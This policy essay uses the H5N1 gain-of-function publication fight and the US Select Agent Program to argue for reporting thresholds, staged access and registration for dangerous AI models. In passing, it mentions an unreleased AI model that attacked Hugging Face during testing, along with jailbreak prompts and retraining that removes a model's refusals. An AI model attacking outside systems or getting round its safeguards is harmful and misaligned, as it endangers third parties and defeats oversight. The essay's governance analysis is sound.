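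This makes it more important to settle the terms in advance. A developer and a government could agree on a test, the tools and time the model gets, and the score that requires a report. They would also need to agree on a baseline, or they would repeat the Boston argument, because a model may help amateurs much more than a search engine does but no more than last year's model did. As with EcoHealth's genome counts, a company could still object that a high score doesn't show the model would really be useful to a weapon-maker. It should be free to object, but only in the report or after it.

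The reporting period should start when a tester first records a score above the threshold. If it starts when the company's leaders accept the result, they can delay the report by continuing to discuss it. Outside testers may also need a right to report directly. In the EcoHealth case, NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan laboratory that produced the result, so the result had to go through EcoHealth in New York first.

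The instruction to "halt at once" is harder to transfer to AI. A virologist who stops avoids making the organism more dangerous, but an AI company that stops testing doesn't learn what the model it has already built can do. It would usually make more sense for the company to pause the model's release, limit internal access to it, and continue testing under tighter security. The security matters because the tests themselves can do damage, as Hugging Face found.

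A penalty for failing to recognize a danger would have little effect without a minimum standard for testing, because a company that fears delay already has a reason not to look closely. If the company sent a short confidential notice within a day or two and a fuller account later, a false alarm would do little harm.

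## The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012: trying to withhold a finished result

A scientist who has reported a dangerous result still has to decide how much of it to publish. In December 2011, on NSABB's advice, American officials asked two teams of virologists, and the journals considering their manuscripts, to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. NSABB called its advice unprecedented in the life sciences. Six months later, both papers had been published with their data and methods.

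### Two manuscripts and a unanimous board

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by 2011 had died. The virus did not spread easily between people, and nobody knew whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led separate NIH-funded teams that tried to find out. Each team produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

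Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The story soon made headlines. He submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature. The journals and their peer reviewers recognized that someone might misuse the findings, and the government asked NSABB to assess both manuscripts.

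The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced NSABB's advice that the journals publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, without the methods and other details. NSABB also wanted the researchers to explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions more fully. The health department agreed and passed the advice to the researchers and journals, who did not have to follow it. The government promised a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

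The board's members explained their reasons in Science on 31 January 2012. They feared that a person, organization or government could use the details to make a similar virus, and that the resulting pandemic might kill more people than the one in 1918. They also thought the world needed to know that H5N1 posed this threat so that health agencies could prepare. They unanimously advised publishing the conclusion without the method, which they thought would preserve most of the benefit and remove most of the danger.

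### The pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The pause covered experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and any work with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012) reports 39 signatories.

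The researchers said they paused their work to allow time for discussion. Fouchier acknowledged that the organizers were also worried that a government might stop the research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. Days later, Kawaoka argued in Nature that it would be "irresponsible" not to continue studying how the virus spreads, the health-policy organization KFF reported.

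The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different worry, which was that countries that had provided flu viruses might now find American officials withholding what scientists had learned from them. The two teams had obtained their original samples through WHO's network. Indonesia and others had complained that they supplied viruses to it and got too little back. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed that countries with dangerous flu viruses would share samples and receive a share of the benefits in return.

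WHO invited 22people to meet in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The group included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both papers in full and in redacted form. They concluded that redacting the papers was not workable and that publishing them in full would be better for public health. But they wanted the journals to wait until someone had explained the research to the public and reviewed the safety questions, and they wanted the pause on experiments to continue.

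According to the National Academies, some critics thought that WHO had invited so many flu virologists that the outcome was predetermined. This is a fair objection to the group's view of the benefits, since virologists tend to value research in their own field, but a weaker one to its practical doubts about redaction. Even the NSABB members who later voted against publishing Fouchier's paper agreed that the government still needed a system for sharing sensitive findings selectively.

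### How the board changed its advice

The government issued its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the day NSABB began a two-day closed meeting on revised versions of the papers. Its members questioned both authors, heard unpublished data on the virus's spread in the wild and received a classified security briefing. They then voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications.

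In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board favored open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or misuse would be so harmful that no benefit could justify the risk. The majority and the six dissenters disagreed about whether either exception applied to Fouchier's paper, largely because they interpreted the evidence differently.

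| Point in dispute | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could the paper soon help someone do harm? | It did not appear so | Yes, immediately and directly |
| Was the altered virus both airborne and highly dangerous? | Apparently not | Apparently yes, and as harmful as the strain it came from |
| Would the data help health agencies watch for a pandemic? | Yes, they applied directly to surveillance | Probably not soon, and they might distract from more relevant changes in nature |

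Several things had changed since December. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets, and Science had given him more space to explain the benefits, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said the board now understood the public-health implications better. The board also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful information, which could damage cooperation on flu.

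The National Academies also give a legal reason. On the advice of government lawyers, NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that it had no authority to redact manuscripts, and the government could not force anyone to withhold the material. The vote therefore doesn't show how many members had come to think the papers were safe, because some may still have preferred to withhold material but concluded that this wasn't possible.

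Collins announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a National Academies timeline. The researchers' pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. They ended it in January 2013 with a letter, Fouchier and García-Sastre's *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, which said the pause had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others.

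### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took Fouchier's own government by surprise. Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no law designed for that, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to European export controls, which exist to stop the spread of weapons technology, and told Fouchier he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal. On 8 March 2012, members of parliament questioned two ministers and a state secretary about the case, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications.

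Fouchier replied that the controls exempt fundamental research. In mid-April he said he would submit the revised paper without a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He soon applied for one under protest, and the government granted it before the end of the month, according to DutchNews' *Controversial bird flu virus will be published in Science after all* (2012).

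His employer, Erasmus, then challenged the licence requirement in court. A court in Haarlem sided with the government in September 2013, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, dates the decision to 22 June, while Arms Control Law gives 15 July. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had no case to bring because it had received its licence. They did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could require a licence at all.

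The exemption did not clearly apply. In an interview with Arms Control Law, van der Bruggen pointed out that Fouchier sometimes called his work fundamental and sometimes said it was meant to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Much of modern biology could fit either description. Van der Bruggen thought that scientists should still expect to need a licence after the appeal, and that anyone who objected would have to sue before applying. A lawsuit could delay a paper for years.

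Export control was also poorly suited to information. Formally, Fouchier could probably have published in a Dutch journal without a licence, even though readers abroad would have seen the paper within minutes. He had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and nobody expects a scientist to get a licence for a conference talk. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a small permanent board to advise scientists on such cases. The government decided that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. In van der Bruggen's view, neither office is independent, because both are part of the government.

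### Why the details came out

American officials started trying to withhold the details far too late. Fouchier had obtained NIH funding four or five years before the Malta conference, according to van der Bruggen, and had to satisfy both Dutch and American rules. He had also served on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct. Yet nobody seems to have settled what would happen to the results if the experiment worked. NIH could have made an agreement on publication a condition of the grant at the funding stage, but by December 2011 it could only ask for the details to be withheld.

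By then it was also hard to keep the information secret. Editors, reviewers and board members had read the manuscripts, and the participants in Geneva soon would. Two teams had reached similar results in different ways using well-known techniques, and the Geneva group thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out whatever the journals removed. Redaction might have delayed less skilled people, but it would have offered little protection against a well-equipped laboratory.

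NSABB concluded in March 2012 that officials should identify such problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready to publish. From February 2013, the health department applied this view in special funding reviews of H5N1 experiments. One criterion was that scientists should expect to share the results widely, so officials could now refuse to fund an experiment if its results would be too dangerous to publish. In 2017, the National Academies reached the same conclusion as NSABB.

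#### No way to tell only some people

The board's original compromise depended on giving the details to people who needed them, such as laboratories that monitored bird flu. The government had no system for this in December and still had none in March. The Geneva group listed the questions that had to be settled: who qualified, which organization would decide, how to send the information securely, and how to keep it confidential afterward. The laboratories were in many countries, each with its own laws. The group saw no prospect of solving all this in a few weeks.

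Removing the details from the papers might even have made those details harder to share. The National Academies explain that information cut from a paper can become subject to American export controls, so a scientist might need a licence to give it to a foreign colleague, such as one at a surveillance laboratory in Indonesia. If a federal agency held the details, a journalist could also obtain them through a freedom-of-information request unless an exemption covered them.

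The 2012 DURC policy allowed agencies to ask scientists for voluntary redactions, but by June 2017 no agency had reported using this power. Controlled access is possible with preparation. In 2025, researchers who had studied AI protein-design tools published their findings but released the sensitive details only to approved applicants.

#### Little law between secrecy and openness

The US government's main tool for compelling secrecy was classification. A 2009 executive order limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and excludes basic research not clearly related to national security. Nuclear information and some patent applications are exceptions to these limits, but there is no exception for biology. Classification would also have kept the details from most of the foreign health officials who needed them, and it would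 have had little force over a Dutch scientist's manuscript in Rotterdam.

Export control was the other option, but in the United States it does not restrict what citizens tell one another inside the country. The constitutional protection of free speech further limits what the government can restrict. According to the National Academies, the government has more freedom to restrict results it has funded, but even then its power may be limited. These rules leave little room for a milder measure, such as requiring a scientist to send the full paper only to approved laboratories. Such a restriction has to come from a contract or the scientist's own choice.

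#### Disagreement about the facts

Even with a good system for controlled access, somebody would have had to decide which facts were dangerous. The 18 voting members of NSABB read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings, yet a third of them disagreed with the rest about how harmful Fouchier's virus was. The experiments could not settle the question because, according to the Geneva group's report, neither study was designed to measure how readily the altered viruses spread or how severe the disease was. Further experiments might have answered it, but they would have been the kind that the researchers had just agreed to pause.

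### The case for publishing, and the case against

Supporters of publication argued that H5N1 was already circulating widely in birds, and that if it could evolve to spread between mammals in a laboratory, it might do so on a farm. Fouchier said that some respected virologists had believed this was impossible, and that a false sense of safety can be dangerous. If health agencies knew what to look for, they could spot a threatening strain early. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes him as saying that affected countries should then "act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks". Officials could also use the data to decide how much vaccine to stockpile and which strains to base it on.

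Fouchier doubted that terrorists would use the work, because altering H5N1 is difficult and they have easier ways to kill people. If he was right, redaction would mainly have hurt scientists and health officials. The NSABB majority also argued that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely, and that redaction could undermine that cooperation.

Opponents of full publication were more concerned about the scale of a possible disaster. A pandemic virus spreads far beyond the people its maker wants to hurt, so even a small chance of misuse might outweigh a fairly large benefit. Publication is also permanent, and a method that only a few experts can use today may be much easier in ten years. Fouchier's point about easier weapons applies to a terrorist who wants a predictable attack, but it is less reassuring about a hostile government or someone who wants as many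 deaths as possible.

The NSABB minority also thought supporters were overstating the benefits. It warned that wild viruses might evolve along different paths from those in the laboratory, so officials could be watching for the wrong changes. Surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The studies showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but did not estimate how likely this was in nature.

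Opponents also worried about accidents. Publication could encourage other laboratories to repeat the work, though it did not make the existing viruses in Rotterdam and Wisconsin more likely to escape. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reported fears that the risk of an accidental release would multiply as more laboratories joined in. This argument became much stronger in 2014, when federal laboratories accidentally shipped live anthrax and a dangerous flu strain, and staff found forgotten vials of live smallpox, as van der Bruggen recounts. If well-funded government laboratories could make such mistakes, a new laboratory with less experience could make them too.

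The surveillance argument justified giving the details to flu laboratories, but it did not require giving them to everyone. Most NSABB members accepted that full publication was the best choice available in March 2012, and they were probably right, because the government had built no alternative. They also expected more dangerous findings soon and urged the government to create a controlled-access system before those arrived.

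### What became of the promised benefits

The record since 2012 supports the modest claims about surveillance better than the ambitious ones about preventing a pandemic. Scientists who sequence new H5N1 samples now routinely look for signs that the virus is adapting to mammals. The two ferret studies helped establish which signs to look for, but so did many other studies, and their effects are hard to separate. The papers' effect on vaccines is even harder to trace, because pandemic-vaccine makers choose strains mainly by watching which viruses are circulating.

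The outbreak in American dairy cattle tested both views in practice. Officials confirmed H5N1 in cows in March 2024, and genetic evidence later suggested that the virus had been spreading among them since late 2023. Once laboratories had samples, they could check them for known warning signs, as the NSABB majority had hoped. But knowing those signs didn't help much during the several months when nobody was testing the cows, which was the weakness the minority had described.

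Fears and ter Meulen (2015) wrote in *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* that scientists still could not say which type of flu would cause the next pandemic, and took this as a reason for more research, with proper safeguards. A skeptic could equally take it as a sign that the benefits of the H5N1 experiments had been overstated.

No publicly known attack or outbreak has come from the two papers. This fits Fouchier's view that terrorists would choose something easier. But it is weak evidence, because even if the papers had created a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, there would most likely have been none in 14 years.

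### Journals and preprints

Science and Nature had more practical control over the papers than any government body. Both agreed to delay publication, though neither had to, and Science then gave Fouchier room for a longer explanation. But in 2017 the National Academies found that journals had no shared policy on dual-use papers and that editors had no regular way to ask government experts for advice.

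A scientist today can bypass journals by posting a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed. The largest site for biology preprints, bioRxiv, screens submissions, but much faster than a journal does. If Fouchier had posted his paper there before telling anyone, NSABB would have been reviewing a document that anyone could already download.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked at how much dual-use material appears on bioRxiv. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms from official control lists, such as the names of dangerous agents, which left 2,361 papers. They then had GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent papers three times each, from 0 to 5, on 17 signs of dual-use concern. They flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on any sign.

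They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, all of which a keyword search had already picked out. If the other 1,361 papers it found were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1% of bioRxiv. This estimate assumes that the search missed no worrying papers, which the researchers doubt.

The study also gives little evidence of how dangerous the flagged papers are. The model read only titles and abstracts, while the details that would help someone repeat an experiment are usually in the methods section. No panel of experts checked the scores on a large scale. When Sharma and colleagues gave the filtered papers to a second AI model, the average score fell from about 1.2 to 0.2, so the number of flagged papers may depend heavily on which model scores them. GPT-4.1's repeated scores did not meet the usual standard of reliability for any of the 17 signs. Some signs also have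 different names in different parts of the paper, which makes it hard to tell which dangers were most common.

The method separated relevant papers from irrelevant ones. Random biology preprints that the search had not picked out scored close to zero, as did preprints from a site that mostly covers other sciences. It could plausibly serve as a low-effort first filter, with experts reading whatever it flags. But the 232 papers are only candidates for review, and nobody yet knows how many would count as DURC.

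The researchers propose publishing open summaries while limiting access to the riskiest methods. NSABB made much the same proposal in 2011, but there was no system for sharing the full papers only with approved readers, and there still isn't one. A preprint site could hold back a flagged paper for a few days, but someone would have to decide who may read the full version and how to check their identity. A site that delayed too many harmless papers might also drive scientists to post them elsewhere.

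### Choosing who may use an AI model

An AI company can let people use a capability without giving them the means to reproduce it. If a model runs on the company's own servers, users can send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. The company can check who they are, record what they ask, block some kinds of request and close accounts. A journal can do none of this once it has sent a paper to its readers.

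OpenAI used this kind of staged access in September 2026. Axios reported that the company had classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattack, the highest in its safety framework, and said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organizations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI in effect published the finding but withheld most of the dangerous capability, which is close to what NSABB wanted for the flu papers.

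Staged access suits cyber capabilities especially well because defenders who get the model first, such as banks and makers of operating systems, can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool. This head start may be short, because rival AI companies often match one another's models about as quickly as the two virology teams reached the same result, which was within months of each other.

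A company that controls access still has to answer most of the questions raised in Geneva. It must decide, usually alone, what counts as a legitimate need and how to verify it. A large American bank can probably get access fairly easily. A small water utility, or a hospital network in a country the company knows little about, may need access just as much but have no contact at the company. In 2012 the countries with the most bird flu feared being left out in the same way. A government could help by agreeing in advance which kinds of defender should get early access, including some abroad.

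The controls can also fail. A user may find a prompt that gets past the refusals, an approved tester may pass on what the model produces, or a thief may copy the weights. Closing an account prevents further use, but it doesn't take back an attack program that the model has already written. The company should therefore keep its strictest controls on requests whose answers would do lasting damage if they leaked.

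None of these controls works once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own computers and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer cannot see what users ask, and deleting the original file does not delete the copies. There are good reasons to publish weights, since outside researchers can study the model closely and small organizations can use it without depending on a large company. But if someone discovers a dangerous capability a month later, nobody, including the developer, can restrict access to it.

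Officials who want a say in who receives such a capability therefore need to hear about it before the weights are public. The developer would have to test the model thoroughly before then, including versions retrained to remove the refusals, because some users will retrain it this way. If the results are doubtful, the company can offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, since it cannot restrict access to the weights once they are public.

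## The Select Agent Program: registration, inspection and reporting backed by law

American officials had considerable power over the H5N1 virus, though they couldn't stop the H5N1 papers from being published. Dangerous strains of bird flu are select agents, so a laboratory in Wisconsin must register with the government, submit its staff to FBI checks and admit inspectors if it wants to keep them.

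These duties come from statute, so unlike the funding policies, they also apply to private companies that take no federal money. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote to the July 2026 research policy that it would need further legislation to stop dangerous gain-of-function research at every American institution.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, runs the program jointly with the Department of Agriculture. According to CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*, a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be fined up to $500,000 for each violation. An individual can be fined up to $250,000, and criminal violations carry up to five years in prison.

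Someone who knowingly keeps a select agent without registering commits a crime, even if she hopes to cure the disease it causes. The federal ban on biological weapons, by contrast, exempts "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes, as the Congressional Research Service explained in 2004.

### From shipments to possession

The program began with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. In findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (2010), Congress warned that individuals could use biological agents as weapons, but said that legitimate researchers should keep their access. The first rules covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to declare it unless it sent it elsewhere.

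In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. The 2002 law fixed this by requiring them to register, and CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) implemented the law with detailed rules on security plans, training, records and inspections, which took effect in February 2003.

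The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so the case remains disputed. If the FBI was right, the attacker had lawful access to anthrax and kept working at the laboratory for years after the new background checks began.

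### How the program works

#### The list

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to list every agent and toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health, considering how it affects people, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines work against it. The Department of Agriculture keeps a matching list for animals and plants. Together, the two lists had nearly 70 entries at the end of 2024, including the 15 agents that the old DURC policies covered.

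The law requires a review of the list at least every two years, but changing the list can take much longer. CDC (2020) announced in March 2020 that it had begun a review. The resulting proposal, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), came out nearly four years later. The Department of Agriculture's final rule, APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), followed in December 2024, and the new lists took effect in January 2025.

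Officials can act faster in an emergency, as they did in 2021 when they added to the list viruses that combine the COVID-19 virus with dangerous features of the original SARS virus. But the entry is too narrow to cover the Boston University virus, which combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

#### Registration and background checks

A start-up that wants to test a new antibiotic against plague must tell CDC which agents it wants, who will handle them, where and for what purpose. Inspectors then visit the site, and the company receives a certificate only after it has met every requirement. It must normally renew the certificate every three years. Approval can be slow. One of the seven applications approved in 2024 dated from 2019, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report.

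The company also needs approval to change what it does. In 2024 officials approved 126 new research aims at laboratories that had already registered. Officials therefore know much more about the purpose of the work than they would from a list of freezers.

Federal regulations require everyone who will handle plague bacteria to get government approval after an FBI check (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*). The FBI searches criminal, immigration and other databases for specific reasons to exclude a person, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. The approval lasts three years. In 2024 the check excluded 18 people, about one for every 230 approvals. Four appealed, and all four lost.

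An electronic search can find a conviction, but it is little help in identifying someone with a clean record who is becoming dangerous. The anthrax case made this weakness clear.

#### The top tier

In a 2010 order reproduced by CustomsMobile, President Obama directed agencies to match security to each agent's risk while limiting the burden on legitimate work. Since 2012 the most dangerous agents, including those that cause plague, anthrax and smallpox, have been regulated more strictly as a group called Tier 1. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must judge for itself whether each person is suitable before giving access, keep watching for signs of trouble afterward, and have stronger physical barriers.

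In 2024, 119 laboratories, just over half of those registered, had approval for at least one agent in Tier 1, the top tier. The suitability checks could catch problems that the FBI's databases miss, but they depend on colleagues being willing to report one another.

#### Inspections and transfers

Inspectors can arrive without warning. They examine laboratories, inventories and records, and a laboratory with serious problems can enter a supervised plan to correct them. The program aims to send its final inspection report within 30 business days. At least 95% of reports met that target in 2024, according to APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded that the share fell to 88% of 164 reports in 2025, a year that included a lapse in funding for both departments that run the program.

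To get a sample from a university, the start-up must have a registered laboratory and get approval before the university ships it. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024, though senders and recipients canceled 47. About a third came from unregistered organizations, mostly importers and hospitals that had found a listed microbe in a patient's sample.

#### Restricted experiments

A few experiments need separate approval, including deliberately making a listed microbe resistant to a useful drug, producing certain extremely potent toxins by genetic engineering, and making the SARS combinations described above. If the start-up wants to test whether plague could develop resistance to its antibiotic, it may have to get permission first, and it also needs permission to keep any resistant strain it makes. In 2024 only two requests met the definition of such an experiment, both involving botulinum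 toxin, and officials approved both.

This list is the closest thing in American law to a general licence for dangerous experiments, but it is short. It does not include making bird flu more transmissible, the experiment that caused the longest public argument in the field. A registered laboratory would have to describe such work to the program, but the strictest legal check would not apply.

#### Theft, loss and release

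A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release as soon as it discovers one, then submit a complete form within seven calendar days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. "Release" includes exposing a worker, even if nothing leaves the building. For a theft or loss, the laboratory must estimate in its first notice how much is missing, when it disappeared and from which room, under the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it. The full form, the program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*, covers whether the laboratory told the FBI, whether it recovered the material and how long the material was missing.

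Unregistered laboratories have the same duty to report. They have also had to use this form when they find a select agent they didn't know they had, like the smallpox vials found at NIH in 2014. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a training company's summary, describes a September 2026 proposal to give such discoveries their own form, which would let officials count them separately from accidents.

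The statute bars federal agencies from releasing individual reports under the freedom-of-information law. This spares laboratories some embarrassment and keeps thieves from learning where pathogens are. The statute does not let agencies withhold the reports from Congress, which also receives yearly totals in documents such as HHS and USDA's *Report to Congress* (2021). The program's first public annual report came out in 2016.

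### What the numbers show

The report for 2024 was still the newest on the page CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* in July 2026. Its main figures were:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered laboratories | 230 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Thefts | 0 |
| Losses | 9 |
| Releases reported by registered laboratories | 83 |
| Releases reported by unregistered laboratories | 190 |
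| Illnesses or deaths from these releases | 0 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The nine losses were less serious than they sound. One laboratory recovered its material, and the other eight cases resulted from poor records, for instance when someone used or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. Poor records are still a security problem, because a laboratory that doesn't know what it has can't tell whether something is missing.

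Most reported releases came from places that don't normally work with select agents. A hospital technician may handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn days later that it contained a dangerous bacterium. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. Registered laboratories seem to contain accidents better, but hospitals also have a harder task because they don't know in advance which samples are dangerous.

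The total is an even worse measure of whether laboratories are becoming safer. HHS and USDA told Congress they had received 83 reports from February 2003 to December 2006, about 21 a year. The 2024 total was 282, about 13 times as many. Laboratory work can't have become 13 times more dangerous. Probably more people know about the duty to report, and more of them report minor exposures.

Changing the list of select agents can also change the number of reported releases. The January 2025 revision removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria to which hospital staff are often exposed, so any sharp fall in reported releases in the 2025 figures may have little to do with better safety.

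A count of reports also omits accidents that nobody reports. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught a *Brucella* infection in the laboratory, and the university did not tell CDC. The 83 reports received by the end of 2006 therefore did not include it. A watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, exposed the case in April 2007 through a public-records request. CDC, which had not found the violation itself, suspended the university's select agent work. The university paid $1 million in 2008, a penalty large enough for other universities to notice.

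The program's best safety claim also depends on which agents are on the list. The program reports that no laboratory worker has died since 2003 from select agent work in a regulated laboratory. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain. Officials had excluded that strain from the rules because they considered it safe, so his death does not contradict the claim.

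The numbers would be easier to interpret if the annual report counted risky procedures as well as people and laboratories. Ten exposures in a year would be alarming if laboratories had carried out 100 such procedures and reassuring if they had carried out a million.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that a sample of supposedly dead anthrax could still grow. It had come from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that produced killed spores for testing detection equipment. Investigators discovered that Dugway had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. Nearly 200 laboratories, in every state and several other countries, had received it either directly or from another laboratory. More than 20 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody fell ill.

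Dugway had registered, and inspectors had visited it. The controls on transfers failed because they covered only live anthrax. Once Dugway declared a batch dead, nobody had to approve the shipment or check that the recipient had registered. The controls therefore depended on one laboratory's test, which the Defense Department later found unreliable.

Dugway's mistake was part of a pattern. GAO reported in 2016 that the program knew of 10 incidents since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, and GAO found 11 more. The program's form had no question about such failures, so officials could not count them reliably. GAO also found that the program had not consistently referred these cases for investigation.

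Officials tightened the rules in 2017, and a laboratory must now prove that its method works before it treats material as harmless. The Agriculture Department proposed further clarifications in a January 2024 notice reproduced by Justia (2024). The weakness took so long to find partly because wrongly declaring material safe causes no incident until someone else tests it.

### Who inspects the inspectors' own laboratories?

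CDC and the Department of Agriculture run laboratories that hold select agents, so they regulate themselves as well as others. GAO concluded in October 2017 that the program was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw and had never formally assessed the risks of that arrangement. The two agencies had taken some precautions, such as having one lead inspections of the other's laboratories, but GAO found that they had generally done so after outsiders complained.

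The obvious alternative is a separate regulator. GAO pointed to Britain, where an independent health and safety agency oversees laboratories. American officials could reply that inspectors need close contact with people who understand the microbes, and that CDC has those people. That expertise is a good reason for CDC to advise on the science, but a weaker one for it to decide penalties that might fall on CDC itself, especially after its own anthrax accident in 2014.

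GAO also questioned whether inspections focused on the most dangerous work. Inspectors can easily check whether a form is signed, but they need more expertise to judge whether a laboratory's method for killing a pathogen works. The problem at Dugway was the laboratory's method.

### Thomas Butler

On 14 January 2003 Texas Tech University told the authorities that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Thomas Butler, a respected plague researcher, had noticed they were gone and told the university. Dozens of FBI agents arrived in Lubbock. Butler soon signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later said that agents had pressed him into signing it.

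Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. In December a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of most charges concerning his handling of plague. It convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania without the required export permission, and the other 44 concerned money from clinical studies that he had not passed on to the university. He received two years in prison, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2005.

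Many scientists, including several Nobel laureates, saw the case as a warning, because Butler had reported a possible loss and the investigation that followed ended his career. The jury did find real crimes, and reporting one problem does not excuse a scientist from others. But a researcher deciding whether to report a missing vial will probably remember the FBI investigation more clearly than the financial charges.

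The Butler case is less relevant to the present rules than people often assume, because the main regulations took effect more than three weeks after the report, and Butler was not convicted of breaking them. Its lesson for later systems is about how to treat people who come forward. The Texas A&M case shows that laboratories also need to fear the consequences of staying silent, and a rule has to make that fear greater than the fear of reporting.

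### Did scientists leave?

The best-known study of the new laws' effect on research found no mass departure of researchers. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws with publications on a common bacterium the laws did not cover. The numbers of papers and authors rose after 2002, as did the rate at which new authors entered the field. Research did not become concentrated in a few large centers, though some had predicted it would.

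They did find two drawbacks. Authors moved in and out of the field faster than in the comparison group, and each million dollars of American research funding produced far fewer papers, making select agent research two to five times as expensive per paper.

The rules can't account for all of that increase. Federal spending on biological defense grew enormously after the attacks, and some of the money went into buildings and large projects that produced few early papers. The spending may also have hidden the rules' deterrent effect, because generous grants attracted new people while others left. The study could not show how many people would have entered the field with the same money and lighter rules.

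Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. A university that found compliance too expensive could truthfully give the same reason, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed to the departures.

### What AI regulators could copy

Registration would be fairly easy to adapt for AI, and New York's RAISE Act already requires large AI developers to register with the state. A fuller version would require each company to list its most capable models, including unreleased ones, where it keeps the weights, and who can copy them. The government would then have known about the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face before the attack happened, although registration alone would not have prevented it.

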